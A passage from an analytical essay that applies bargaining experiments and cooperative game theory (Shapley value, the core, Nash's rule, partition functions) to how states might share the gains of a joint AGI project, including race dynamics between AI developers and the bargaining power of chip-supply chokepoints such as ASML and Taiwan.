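Experiments can show which of these rules people follow when they bargain for real money. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that the outside-option principle predicted deals better than the common practice of using the outside option as the threat point in Nash's formula. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that bargaining would end and who moved first. Its data, however, largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. People without an outside option demanded more than the theory allowed, and many outcomes were inefficient, although behaviour tended to shift in the predicted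 direction.

*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports an experiment with fewer rules on the bargaining. Pairs of participants, nearly all students, had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned real money. The 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo could chat and make as many proposals as they liked, and most faced 12 different situations. The most common agreement was equal earnings. On average, the agreements were closest to the most equal division that left neither person worse off than with no deal, which is the outside-option rule for two people. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules predicted the agreements poorly.

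The same experiment tested each of Nash's conditions separately. The agreements supported his conditions about waste, symmetry and unavailable options, but not the one about units. Participants could see each other's earnings and tried to equalise them, so the agreements depended heavily on how much money each hen brought its owner. Governments can't see each other's gains from AGI so clearly, so they may try less hard to equalise them.

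In five of the 12 situations, one person would have earned more by refusing an equal division. A significant minority of pairs still agreed to divide equally when that person gave up at most 44 percent of what refusal would have brought. Few did when the loss was 62 percent or more. An equal split of the joint project would give the Leader a third less than its solo value, which is within the range some of these students accepted. But the students in Paris earned about €11 on average, plus a fee for turning up, and none of the students had to defend the deal to a legislature.

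In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), participants made less use of their bargaining positions than theory predicts, even though they had earned those positions rather than being handed them by the experimenter. They earned their disagreement payoffs, the amounts each would receive without a deal. About a quarter of the time, one of the two was due more than half of the total this way.

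Groups of three behave similarly. In *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games* (Nash, Nagel and colleagues, 2012), players repeatedly chose whether to hand their power to another player, who then divided the coalition's earnings. In a single round, a strong player with this power often divided the money roughly in line with the Shapley value. Over all rounds, however, equal division was the best prediction for about 80 percent of the groups, and players who kept too much tended to lose the others' votes. States in a long project with regular budget votes would have a similar reason not to keep too much, as long as the strongest member couldn't take the project's machines and leave.

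Strength can also be a direct disadvantage. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) found, in a laboratory and on two online platforms, that weaker players often formed coalitions without the strongest one. The strongest players claimed larger shares, and the weaker ones expected this and turned to each other from the start. In the experiments in *Too Big to Prevail*, being too strong could hurt a player if members could renegotiate the split after the coalition formed. A Leader might therefore gain by committing to a division in advance. The comparison holds only if the other states can do without the Leader, and in the three-state example they could make just 40 without it.

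Chessa and colleagues tested two bargaining procedures on 176 students in Osaka, who played in groups of four. Both procedures should lead to the Shapley value on average if everyone plays perfectly.

Under the offer procedure, the computer picks a player at random to propose a division, which takes effect only if everyone else accepts. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with what it could make alone and the rest carry on. In the three-state example, perfect play would give the Supplier 30 if it proposed first and 15 if either of the others did, for an average of 20. But whenever the Supplier got 15, it and the proposer could do better by leaving together. If the Leader proposed, the Leader would get 60, the Challenger 25 and the Supplier 15, but the Leader and the Supplier could make 80 together instead of 75. If the Challenger proposed, the Leader would get 65, the Challenger 20 and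 the Supplier 15, but the Challenger and the Supplier could make 40 together instead of 35. Under the demand procedure, players take turns announcing what they want for joining, and a coalition can form once it makes enough to meet all its members' demands.

Everyone who could contribute joined a single group in 61.9 percent of games under the offer procedure and 40.1 percent under the demand procedure. When such a group formed, payoffs were much closer to the Shapley values under the demand procedure. The contrast was clearest in a game where one player added nothing to any coalition. That player received 13 out of 100 on average under offers and nothing under demands. People who had to propose a complete division seemed reluctant to give another player nothing.

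Choosing the proposer at random looks like a flaw, so in *The effect of choosing a proposer through a bidding procedure* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) the same team let players bid for the right to propose instead. Bidding did even worse than the offer procedure, probably because participants found it hard to follow.

In *An experimental Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), another 344 students played the same games under looser rules that let them revise their offers or demands at any time for five to six minutes. Across all four games combined, everyone who could contribute joined in 74 percent of negotiations, compared with 50 percent under the two stricter procedures, although the improvement wasn't statistically significant in every game. First offers were no more successful than before, and the improvement came from revising them. Proposals closer to an equal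 division were more likely to succeed. These results are an argument against take-it-or-leave-it drafts at a treaty conference.

Most of these experiments gave people full information about what every coalition could earn, yet participants often missed the stable outcome. In *Humans and the core partition*, Collins and Etemadidavan (2022) ran 62 trials of a game in which players earn money by matching left and right gloves. Players formed the coalitions that theory predicts in about 42 percent of the trials. Governments would have to bargain with much rougher estimates, though they would have expert advisers and far more time than the six minutes these players had.

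### Who decides what counts as a contribution?

The laboratory results don't settle which division would be fair. Shapley's rule is appealing because it rewards what each state brings and ignores who signed first. It also gives replaceable states more than the core does. Suppose one player has a right-hand glove, two others each have a left-hand one, and a pair is worth 1. The core gives everything to the owner of the right-hand glove, while the Shapley value gives each of the others a sixth. De Clippel and Rozen, whose work Chessa and colleagues summarise, asked people to recommend shares for others, and the answers fell between the Shapley value and an equal split. A division halfway between the two would give the three states 46⅔, 26⅔ and 26⅔, and the Leader would refuse it.

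Paying for contributions is difficult because most of them are hypothetical. The calculation uses the worth of smaller coalitions that will never form if the project succeeds, and each state has a reason to dispute the estimates. If the Leader exaggerated its solo value by one unit, its share would rise by a third of a unit under the Shapley value and by two thirds of a unit under Nash's rule. Under the outside-option rule, its share would rise by a full unit once the solo value exceeded an equal share.

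Somebody must also decide which orders of joining are realistic. If no project could begin without the Leader, only the orders that start with it would count, and the average would be 50–20–30. If the Leader always joined last, the average would be 60–25–15. The Supplier's share would fall from 30 to 15 even though no coalition's worth had changed.

Shares based on contribution also depend on whether earlier contributions count. The Leader's 50 may include the work of engineers whom the Challenger's universities trained and machines that the Supplier's firms sold to it. The Leader could reply that it paid for the machines and that the engineers chose to move. Cooperative game theory can't resolve this dispute, because it takes the worth of each coalition as given. The null-player condition raises a harder question, because it gives nothing to a country that adds nothing to any coalition.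 A country with no compute, talent or chip industry might be in that position, even if an accident at the project could harm its people.

Nash's rule avoids most of these arguments, since it needs only the total and each state's position if the talks fail. It also gives every member the same gain, which seems fair if the project needs every state to sign. But it rewards a state for making the others' alternatives worse. If the Leader blocked chip sales to the Challenger and cut the Challenger's solo value from 10 to zero, Nash's division would become 66⅔–16⅔–16⅔. The Leader would gain 3⅓ without contributing anything more. It would gain half as much under Shapley's rule and nothing under the outside-option rule.

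Poorer states may also do badly under Nash's rule because each further unit is worth less to them than the one before. Suppose two states divide 40, neither has an alternative to a deal, and one state's benefit grows with the square root of the money it receives. The product of their benefits is largest when this state gets 13⅓ and the other gets 26⅔. A government that badly needs the first few units would therefore receive the smaller share. Defenders of the rule can answer that it is meant to predict what bargainers will accept, not to set a standard of justice, and that states may not sign a treaty that ignores bargaining power. However, its predictions were poor in Paris and Tokyo.

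The outside-option rule comes closest to what people did there, and it treats states as equals unless one of them would really leave. But under both this rule and its stable version, 50–20–30, the Leader would get only the 50 it could make alone and none of the 40 that cooperation adds. If it had underestimated its solo value by even one unit, it would lose by joining. At the centre of the core the Leader would get 56⅔, so it could underestimate its solo value by up to 6⅔ without losing, and the other two would each get 3⅓ less than in the stable version.

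## How does what outsiders do change the value of a coalition?

In the three-state example, the Challenger makes 10 alone whether or not the other two work together. That is unlikely to be true of AGI. If the Leader and the Supplier pooled their compute and equipment, they might take the Challenger's customers or gain a military lead over it. They might also make a disaster less likely, which would benefit the Challenger even though it paid for none of the work.

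Economists call the effects of outsiders' actions on a coalition's value externalities. Standard cooperative game theory rules them out because it gives each coalition a single number, whatever outsiders do. Maskin (2016), in *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?*, suggests this may be why economists rarely use the theory, since interactions between coalitions are central to subjects such as competition between companies and trade between nations.

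### A worth for every grouping

*N‐person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) replaced the single number for a coalition's worth with a partition function. A partition sorts all the players into separate coalitions. If π is a partition that includes coalition T, then V(T, π) is what T is worth under that partition.

If a coalition's value depends on how outsiders group themselves, describing every possible coalition of three states takes ten values instead of seven. The coalition of all three still has one value, and so does each pair, because the third state can only be alone. A single state has two, one for when the others work separately and one for when they work together. For six states, the count is 674 instead of 63, and for ten states it is more than half a million.

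Suppose the original solo values of 50, 10 and 0 apply when all three states work separately. The table adds two invented sets of values for a state that stays outside while the other two cooperate. The values of the pairs and the full project do not change.

| State outside | Others work separately | Others together: race-like case | Others together: free-safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 50 | 42 | 55 |
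| Challenger | 10 | 4 | 19 |
| Supplier | 0 | 0 | 28 |

In the race-like case, the pair's progress takes customers or security away from the outsider. In the free-safety case, the pair lowers everybody's risk of a disaster. The Supplier gains most from this because it has no AI programme for the pair to outcompete.

*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) uses the economist Isa Hafalir's definitions, under which externalities are positive if a coalition gains when outsiders merge and negative if it loses.

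Negative externalities can lead states to form a project that leaves them worse off as a group. Suppose three equal states make 20 each working separately. Two of them could make 50 together, but this would reduce the third to 5. All three together could make 56. Each merger raises the combined total of the states that take part, since the first two make 50 instead of 40, and all three then make 56 instead of 55. But the three states end up with 56, down from 60. States that joined an AGI project mainly for fear of being left out could be in this position.

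### What a departing state expects

With externalities, states considering leaving, alone or as a group, have to predict how the others will respond. The core therefore depends on which prediction they make, and game theorists have proposed several.

The oldest approach assumes that outsiders harm the coalition as much as they can. Under the alpha assumption, a coalition's worth is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do. Under the beta assumption, the coalition can respond to the outsiders' move, and its worth is the least they can hold it to. Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, traces this pessimism to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who concentrated on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In those games, outsiders who pursue their own interests also do the coalition the most harm. Chan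 considers the alpha assumption too pessimistic for other games. In an AGI project, it would mean assuming that the remaining members would sabotage a leaver's data centres or cut off its chips however much this harmed them too.

*The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, by Chander and Tulkens, proposes a milder reaction for states that share a pollution problem. Under its gamma assumption, the states left behind stop cooperating and each does what is best for itself. The solo values in the example are 50, 10 and 0 in both cases, so the core is the same as before.

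Pollution models that make this assumption have a formula for side payments. In *Dynamic Core-Theoretic Cooperation in a Two-Dimensional International Environmental Model*, Germain, Tulkens and Magnus (2009) give each country what it would have had without any cooperation, plus a share of the gains in proportion to the damage it suffers from each unit of pollution. They show that no group of countries would then leave, provided that damage rises linearly with pollution. This guarantee doesn't extend to every kind of project. In the three-state example, equal shares of the gain would give the Nash division, which is outside the core. A division would be stable only if neither of the other two states received more than a quarter of the gain, leaving the Supplier at least half.

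The delta assumption, from Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz, is that the states left behind stay together. In the race-like case, this lowers the solo values to 42, 4 and 0 but doesn't change the core, because the alternatives open to pairs already guarantee each state more than that. In the free-safety case, the core is empty because the three states would insist on 55, 19 and 28.

Whether the free-safety project is stable therefore depends entirely on whether the other members would carry on after one left. In *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, Chander and Tulkens (2005) argue that carrying on would be irrational if the missing member mattered, because the others would be tolerating its free ride. If the others would break up instead, a member thinking of leaving would foresee losing the benefits it had hoped to get for free, and would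 stay. Chander and Tulkens accept that tolerating a small country's departure may be rational.

The economist Scott Barrett did not find this threat credible, and the example shows why. Whichever state leaves, the remaining two make more together than apart, so they would never split up if they considered only what to do next. If the Challenger leaves, the Leader and the Supplier can make 80 together but only 50 apart. The remaining pair can make 40 together and 10 apart if the Leader leaves, and 70 together and 60 apart if the Supplier leaves.

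Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, answers that states may look further ahead. He assumes that coalitions can freely merge or break apart and that they care about their final payoffs rather than their immediate ones. A breakup could then be worthwhile if it brought the leaver back. Suppose the figures are annual and the members had agreed on the centre of the core, 56⅔–16⅔–26⅔. If the Challenger left, the Leader and the Supplier would lose 30 for each year they stayed apart, and gain 3⅓ a year once the Challenger returned. The restored project would have to last nine times as long as the breakup to make up for the loss. If the Supplier left instead, three times as long would be enough. Governments would be unlikely to try this if they feared that a rival might pull ahead during even one lost year.

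A state's uncertainty about what the others would do if it left can help the project. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let each coalition assign probabilities to the possible groupings of outsiders, and these beliefs need not be accurate. Suppose each of the three states in the free-safety case thinks the other two would stay together with probability p. The solo options are then worth 50 + 5p, 10 + 9p and 28p on average, which add up to 60 + 42p. A stable division exists as long as p is no more than 20/21, so even a 5 percent chance that the others would break up is enough. The range is this wide only because the solo options add up to 102 when the others are certain to stay together, which is just above the 100 available to divide.

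Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove a more general result for identical players. When externalities are positive, a core exists if coalitions expect outsiders to find it harder to form a few large groups as the number of outsiders grows. For the three-player case, they also assume that a lone player thinks the other two are unlikely to team up. This reasoning is less convincing for an AGI project if the members who remain after a state leaves already share a treaty, a budget and data centres.

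### The lone-exit test

If members expect the others to stay together, one sum shows whether side payments can prevent single departures. The full project N passes the lone-exit test if:

V(N) ≥ the sum, over every member i, of what i would get by leaving alone while the rest stay together

If a project's total value at least equals the sum of its members' exit payoffs, it can give every member its exit payoff and divide any surplus. If the total is smaller, any division leaves at least one member with less than it could get by leaving.

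| State | Exit payoff, race-like case | Exit payoff, free-safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 42 | 55 |
| Challenger | 4 | 19 |
| Supplier | 0 | 28 |
| Sum | 46 | 102 |
| Worth of the full project | 100 | 100 |

The race-like project has 54 left over after covering these claims. The free-safety project is 2 short, even though it produces more in total than any other arrangement. The three states would together produce 95 if the Leader stayed out, 99 if the Challenger did, 98 if the Supplier did, and 60 if all three worked separately.

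The test covers only the case of one state leaving on its own. The earlier variant with strong pairs had no stable division, but it would pass the test if solo values didn't depend on what others did, because its solo values add up to only 60. Climate economists have still built transfer schemes on the test, since a treaty that fails it cannot hold even if states can only leave on their own.

In the free-safety case, any two states would make more together than apart. The Leader and the Supplier, for example, would make 80 together and 50 apart. But they would need 83 for each to do as well as it would by staying out while the other two cooperated. The Leader and the Challenger would need 74 and make 70, and the Challenger and the Supplier would need 47 and make 40. Whichever pair formed, at least one member would rather have been the outsider. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for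 the other two to form a project, and if all three wait, they make 60 in total.

### Why the full project might never form

Maskin shows how bargaining can fail to reach the best arrangement. In his example, players 1 and 2 can make 12 together, players 1 and 3 can make 13, players 2 and 3 can make 14, and all three can make 24. A player alone makes nothing, but if the other two cooperate, it gets 9 from the public goods they produce.

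The players arrive at the negotiations in order. If player 2 turns down player 1, the two compete to sign up player 3. Player 1 would bid up to 4, because it could make 13 with player 3 but would get 9 by losing. Player 2 could make 14 with player 3 and would also get 9 by losing, so it would bid up to 5. It wins by paying 4 and keeps 10. To bring everyone in, player 1 would have to pay 10 to player 2 and 9 to player 3, leaving itself 5. It stays out instead and collects 9. The other two then cooperate, and the players make 23 in total instead of 24. Maskin reaches a similar conclusion for every other order of arrival. His game also fails the lone-exit test, since the three exit payoffs add up to 27, more than the 24 the players can make together.

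The same procedure has the same effect in the free-safety case. Suppose the Leader arrives first, then the Challenger and then the Supplier. If the Leader and the Challenger compete for the Supplier, the Leader wins by paying it 21 and keeps 59, while the Challenger gets 19 outside the coalition. To form the full project, the Leader would have to pay the Challenger 19 and the Supplier 28, and would keep only 53. In four of the six orders the Leader and the Supplier end up as partners, and in the other two the Leader and the Challenger do. In the race-like case, the full project forms in all six orders.

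Chander and Tulkens object that Maskin builds the result into his assumptions by letting a player cut off communication. In his example, the players could still gain 1 by reopening talks after the pair has formed. They say he agreed that everyone would join if players could not break off contact. Their objection is good if a departure would make the whole project collapse. But if the others would carry on, reopening talks would leave the same shortage, because 24 still can't cover claims of 27.

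The better result in the race-like case may not extend to larger groups. *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities* (de Clippel and Serrano, 2008) presents a four-player game without positive externalities in which Maskin's procedure still leads to an inefficient outcome. *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) studies bargaining with randomly chosen proposers. Players agree without delay if every possible merger is profitable, but the coalitions they form are not necessarily efficient.

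In Bloch and Gomes's *Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options* (2004), very patient players can reach an efficient outcome if what each gets by leaving doesn't depend on what the others do. What a state got by leaving an AGI project would usually depend on what the other states did.

### Dividing the gains when contributions depend on outsiders

If the full project forms, a rule that divides gains by contribution has to specify how outsiders group themselves when it measures each contribution. Roger Myerson extended the Shapley value to partition functions in 1977. In 2007, Inés Macho-Stadler, David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein proposed another extension, which averages a coalition's worth over the possible groupings of outsiders before applying Shapley's formula. A simpler option is to treat every outsider as separate. The table shows the results for Leader, Challenger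 and Supplier, in that order, with equal weights in the average.

| Outsiders counted as | Race-like case | Free-safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 60–20–20 | 60–20–20 |
| Average of the two | 59⅙–19⅔–21⅙ | 57¾–18¾–23½ |
| Together | 58⅓–19⅓–22⅓ | 55½–17½–27 |

The Supplier gains in both cases when the calculation treats outsiders as a group, but for different reasons. In the race-like case, the value of acting alone falls by 8 for the Leader and 6 for the Challenger when the others unite, but does not fall for the Supplier. In the free-safety case, the Supplier gains far more than the other two from standing outside. The choice of method alone can move 7 units to the Supplier.

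Maskin objects that such extensions assume everyone joins. In the free-safety case, at least one member would leave under each of the three divisions if it expected the remaining members to stay together. Even the division in the bottom row gives the Challenger and the Supplier less than they could get by leaving.

Bargaining rules have the same difficulty, but they can at least take the alternatives into account. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) apply Nash's rule to the players' individual threat points but rule out divisions that a coalition could improve on. With the original solo values, this changes the three-state division from 63⅓–23⅓–13⅓ to 60–20–20. The result is the same if the threat points are the race-like exit payoffs. They extend the approach to externalities by letting each coalition divide its own gains this way while competing with the others,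 and they discuss research coalitions as one application.

### Does an AGI project help or harm the states outside it?

Fudenberg and Koh include both kinds of externality in their model of two competing AI firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its capability, from a pause at speed 0 to a race at speed 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a race. If the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

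Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. The rival's restraint can also protect both firms from disaster.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant risk of disaster that would make a race from the edge of safety worth the same to the firms:

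- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot keep pace with safety forever.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a race at all times is not.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which put the limits at 0.5 and 1, and an effective hazard of 0.9. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races would earn 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it raced from the start, and 0.3396 if it slowed down until the rival caught up and then raced again. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep the firm racing, even though both firms would earn more if both paced.

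In this model, more damaging competition can make restraint easier. When each firm's progress takes more from the other (a higher β), the two have less to gain from racing together. The minimum level of risk at which pacing is possible therefore falls, while the maximum stays the same.

The model doesn't directly show which case fits a joint AGI project. It has two firms and no coalitions or side payments, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that restraint would be easier if the firms considered wider social losses. Governments should care more about those losses than firms do, but they may also fear a rival's military lead more than a company fears losing sales.

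Still, the model suggests that the sign could differ between members. Risk depends on how far the most capable developer is ahead of safety. A Leader that left a cautious project and raced would bring back the danger it hoped the others would remove. The Supplier has no programme of its own, so it could leave and still benefit from the others' caution. Suppose the Leader and the Challenger had their race-like exit payoffs and the Supplier had its free-safety one. These payoffs would sum to 42 + 4 + 28 = 74, so the project would pass the lone-exit test. But the Supplier's share in the core would be between 28 and 30, compared with 20 to 30 in the original example.

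The project's own plans also affect outsiders' position. If members pooled their chips to move faster, outsiders would be in something closer to a race, but an agreement among members to slow down would make outsiders safer without requiring them to slow down too.

Several kinds of evidence would help settle the sign. Companies' revenues before and after a rival's release could show how large β is compared with α, at least in commercial markets. Records of accidents and near misses could show whether danger comes mainly from the most advanced developer or from the least careful one. If careless developers well behind the frontier could also cause a disaster, a cautious joint project would protect outsiders much less. It would also help to know how much of the project's safety work outsiders could copy and whether they would use it.

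In a version of the model where progress stays hidden until a firm deploys its system, a firm that breaks an agreement to pace can build a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing may then fail if the delay is too long. A state that could leave in secret would therefore have a higher exit payoff than one whose data centres were open to inspectors.

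Governments' behaviour is also evidence of what they expect from staying outside. A state that expected the project to make it safer even if it didn't contribute would encourage the others to go ahead without it, while a state that feared a race would try to join the project or stop it. Governments' statements are weaker evidence, because any state that wants a larger side payment has a reason to claim it would be comfortable outside.

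## How large a share can the states that control chip supply demand?

The Supplier in the three-state example stands for the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. These states have little of the world's AI compute, but nobody can currently make the best AI chips without their companies. They are chokepoint holders, states that control an input to advanced chips which others cannot soon replace. The United States is also one, because American companies design most AI chips and write most of the software for designing them.

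### Who can withhold what

| Input | Main producers | Governments that can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon | ASML in the Netherlands | The Netherlands, and the United States for machines with American parts |
| Fabrication of AI chips | TSMC in Taiwan | Taiwan, and the United States for chips made with American technology |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | South Korea and the United States |
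| Chipmaking materials and other tools | Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron, and American and European rivals | Japan, and the United States for tools with American parts |
| Chip design and design software | Nvidia, Synopsys and Cadence in the United States | The United States |

The clearest monopoly is in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which leading chips require. Only ASML makes the machines (Kwang and Lee, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for one of the light-sensitive coatings used with older machines (James 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*).

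A chokepoint holder's power depends on more than its market share. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds the cost of switching suppliers, the time needed to approve a new one, the size of buyers' stockpiles and the time needed to build a new factory. A state with 60 percent of a market where buyers need five years to switch may have more leverage than one with 90 percent of a market where they can switch in months.

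States' legal authority over chipmaking equipment often overlaps. ASML's EUV machines depend on a light source from Cymer in the United States, and on lasers from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss, both in Germany, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin*. ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines also contain American parts. In October 2023 the United States used these parts as grounds to restrict shipments of two DUV models that the Dutch government had not yet controlled, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*.

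### Why the Supplier is sure of 20

The Supplier owes its guaranteed 20 to having two possible partners. It equals the amount by which the combined worth of its two pairs exceeds the worth of the full project:

v(Leader, Supplier) + v(Challenger, Supplier) − v(N) = 80 + 40 − 100 = 20

Suppose an export rule bars the Supplier from working with the Challenger alone. That pair would then be worth only the 10 that the Challenger makes by itself, and the sum would be −10. The Supplier could still get up to 30, the amount it adds to the other two, but could also get nothing. The Leader's maximum would rise from 60 to 90. Under Shapley's rule, the Supplier's share would fall from 20 to 15.

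American pressure on allies to stop selling to China therefore also weakens the bargaining position that the Netherlands or Japan would have with the United States in talks over a joint AGI project.

### When the Challenger builds its own machines

The Supplier's other danger is that the Challenger learns to make the equipment. Suppose the Challenger can bring its own machines to any project it joins, so that it eventually creates a value of 40 alone and 100 with the Leader. All other values stay the same.

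| Challenger's progress towards full replacement | Challenger alone | Leader and Challenger | Supplier's share in a stable division |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 70 | 20 to 30 |
| One third | 20 | 80 | Exactly 20 |
| Two thirds | 30 | 90 | No stable division |
| Complete | 40 | 100 | No stable division |

After one third of the progress, the only stable division is 60–20–20. Beyond that point, no division is stable, even though the Challenger's machines are still far from matching the Supplier's.

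If the Supplier can be fully replaced, it adds nothing to what the other two can make together, so they would do better to leave it out than to give it any share. But the Leader and the Supplier could still make 80 together while the Challenger made 40 alone, for a total of 120, compared with 100 from the joint project. The joint project is therefore worthwhile only if racing between the two blocs would destroy at least 20. If racing reduced each bloc's output by exactly 10, the only stable division would give 70 to the Leader, 30 to the Challenger and nothing to the Supplier.

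The Supplier would then be better off if the project failed, because in a divided world it would still add 30 to the Leader's bloc and could bargain for some of that. A government in this position has a reason to discourage the two largest powers from cooperating, unless they promise it a share before the substitute arrives.

China is probably still early in this process. Korea JoongAng Daily reports industry estimates that Chinese chipmakers will install about five domestic immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type of DUV, in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. The machines would mainly make 28-nanometre chips for cars and appliances. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a move towards limited commercial deployment. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* is more sceptical.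 It cites a UBS analyst for the comparison in its title and says that no Chinese company has established mass production of these machines.

James's article dates the first viable Chinese machine that can make 7-nanometre chips to 2038. Forecasts that far ahead are unreliable, and China can make some AI chips without such a machine. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) explains that Chinese factories already make Huawei's Ascend chips by exposing each wafer several times on imported DUV machines, though at higher cost and with more defects. China could therefore become a stronger competitor well before it can replace ASML's machines with its own.

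### Several suppliers, each of them necessary

The example has one Supplier, but a real project would need several. In 1838 Augustin Cournot studied two monopolists whose products are useful only in combination, such as the copper and zinc in brass. Each raises its price to add its own margin and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. Buyers pay more than they would if one monopolist sold both products, and the two sellers earn less between them.

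Suppose the inputs a project needs cost nothing to make, and the project buys 120 − P units of compute when their combined price is P. With n suppliers, each sets its price at 120/(n + 1).

| | Combined price | Units bought | Suppliers' total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier of everything | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Two suppliers | 80 | 40 | 3,200 |
| Five suppliers | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

The same problem arises when suppliers demand shares of the project instead of setting prices. Suppose two states each make half of the Supplier's equipment, and neither half works without the other. Each could stop the project from gaining 30, so each might ask for close to 30. But the Leader and the Challenger can make 70 without them, so the two suppliers can get at most 30 between them. Together they are still sure of 20, but neither is sure of anything individually, because a stable division could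 give their whole joint share to the other. Shapley's rule would give them 12½ each. Their combined 25 is more than the 20 that a single Supplier would get, because under this rule each gains from being able to block the other's contribution.

The usual remedy is a joint offer. Shapiro, an economist who studied a similar problem in products that need many patents, favours package licensing when the patents are complements but not when they are substitutes. By the same reasoning, a project could welcome a single offer from the makers of lithography machines and memory, but not from two rival memory producers. Suppliers making a joint offer would have to check whether the project counted them as one party, since under Nash's rule a single delegation gets only one share of the gain.

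The problem may also be smaller in negotiations than in markets with posted prices. *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining* (Spulber 2016) models suppliers that first offer schedules of quantities and prices and then bargain with each buyer. The suppliers reach the output that a single seller of the whole bundle would choose, at lower total prices. A treaty conference would be more like this bargaining than like Cournot's market, unless each government arrived with a demand it had already promised its voters.

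### Why a chokepoint holder might sell early

Sources disagree about how long this kind of power lasts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, argues that concentrated control of inputs to a widely used technology lasts and tends to entrench itself. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* agrees that restrictions hurt at first, because buyers cannot quickly approve new suppliers, but expects stockpiling, subsidies and parallel industries to weaken them over time. ASML's long monopoly supports the first view when buyers keep their access, while China's spending on lithography supports the second when buyers are cut off.

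A state that controls chip supply may lose much of its power if buyers replace even part of that supply. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models powerful states that threaten to change trade or financial relationships. An earlier version estimates that the power states gain from such threats rises disproportionately as they approach control of an input's entire supply. Clayton and colleagues therefore conclude that buyers could gain much of their security from modest diversification.

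Demanding a high price can also lead others to replace the Supplier sooner. The Supplier would collect 150 if it demanded 30 a year and was replaced after five years, but 200 if it demanded 20 a year and was replaced after ten. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant state can similarly benefit from committing to limit its coercion, because others then have less reason to avoid its network.

The Supplier gains by waiting only if the gains from AGI grow faster than the chokepoint weakens. Suppose it could sell its claim now for 25, or wait five years until the project is worth twice as much. If a substitute would reduce the claim to zero, waiting is better on average only if the chokepoint has a more than even chance of lasting that long. The Supplier would also want a form of payment it would keep after a substitute arrives, such as equity or a copy of the model instead of an annual payment.

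### What holders have obtained so far

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) gives the best-known account of how states use chokepoints. Global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it to gather information or cut others off, provided it has the laws and agencies to do so. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the result as a bargaining advantage over others in a "contained system". If that advantage translated easily into payment, the Netherlands and Taiwan should have done very well since the United States widened its chip restrictions on China in 2022.

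The Netherlands has mostly made concessions. Under heavy American pressure, it blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China in 2019, then required licences for newer DUV machines in 2023. In September 2024 it extended its rules to two older models that the United States had already restricted, as Evertiq's *China 'dissatisfied' with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* reports. No payment was announced in return, but the Dutch government took over licensing of the two older models from Washington, which gave it back some control over ASML.

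American lawmakers are now asking more of allies. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to match US restrictions. After that, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines at designated Chinese factories. The Dutch foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to stop the bill, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

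The Netherlands keeps leverage over China after ASML sells its machines there, because the machines need maintenance. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without maintenance, Chinese factories' yields would decline within 12 to 18 months. It also gives ASML's estimate that a full servicing ban would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. A ban could end the leverage, since critics of the MATCH Act expect Chinese engineers to take the machines apart and copy them.

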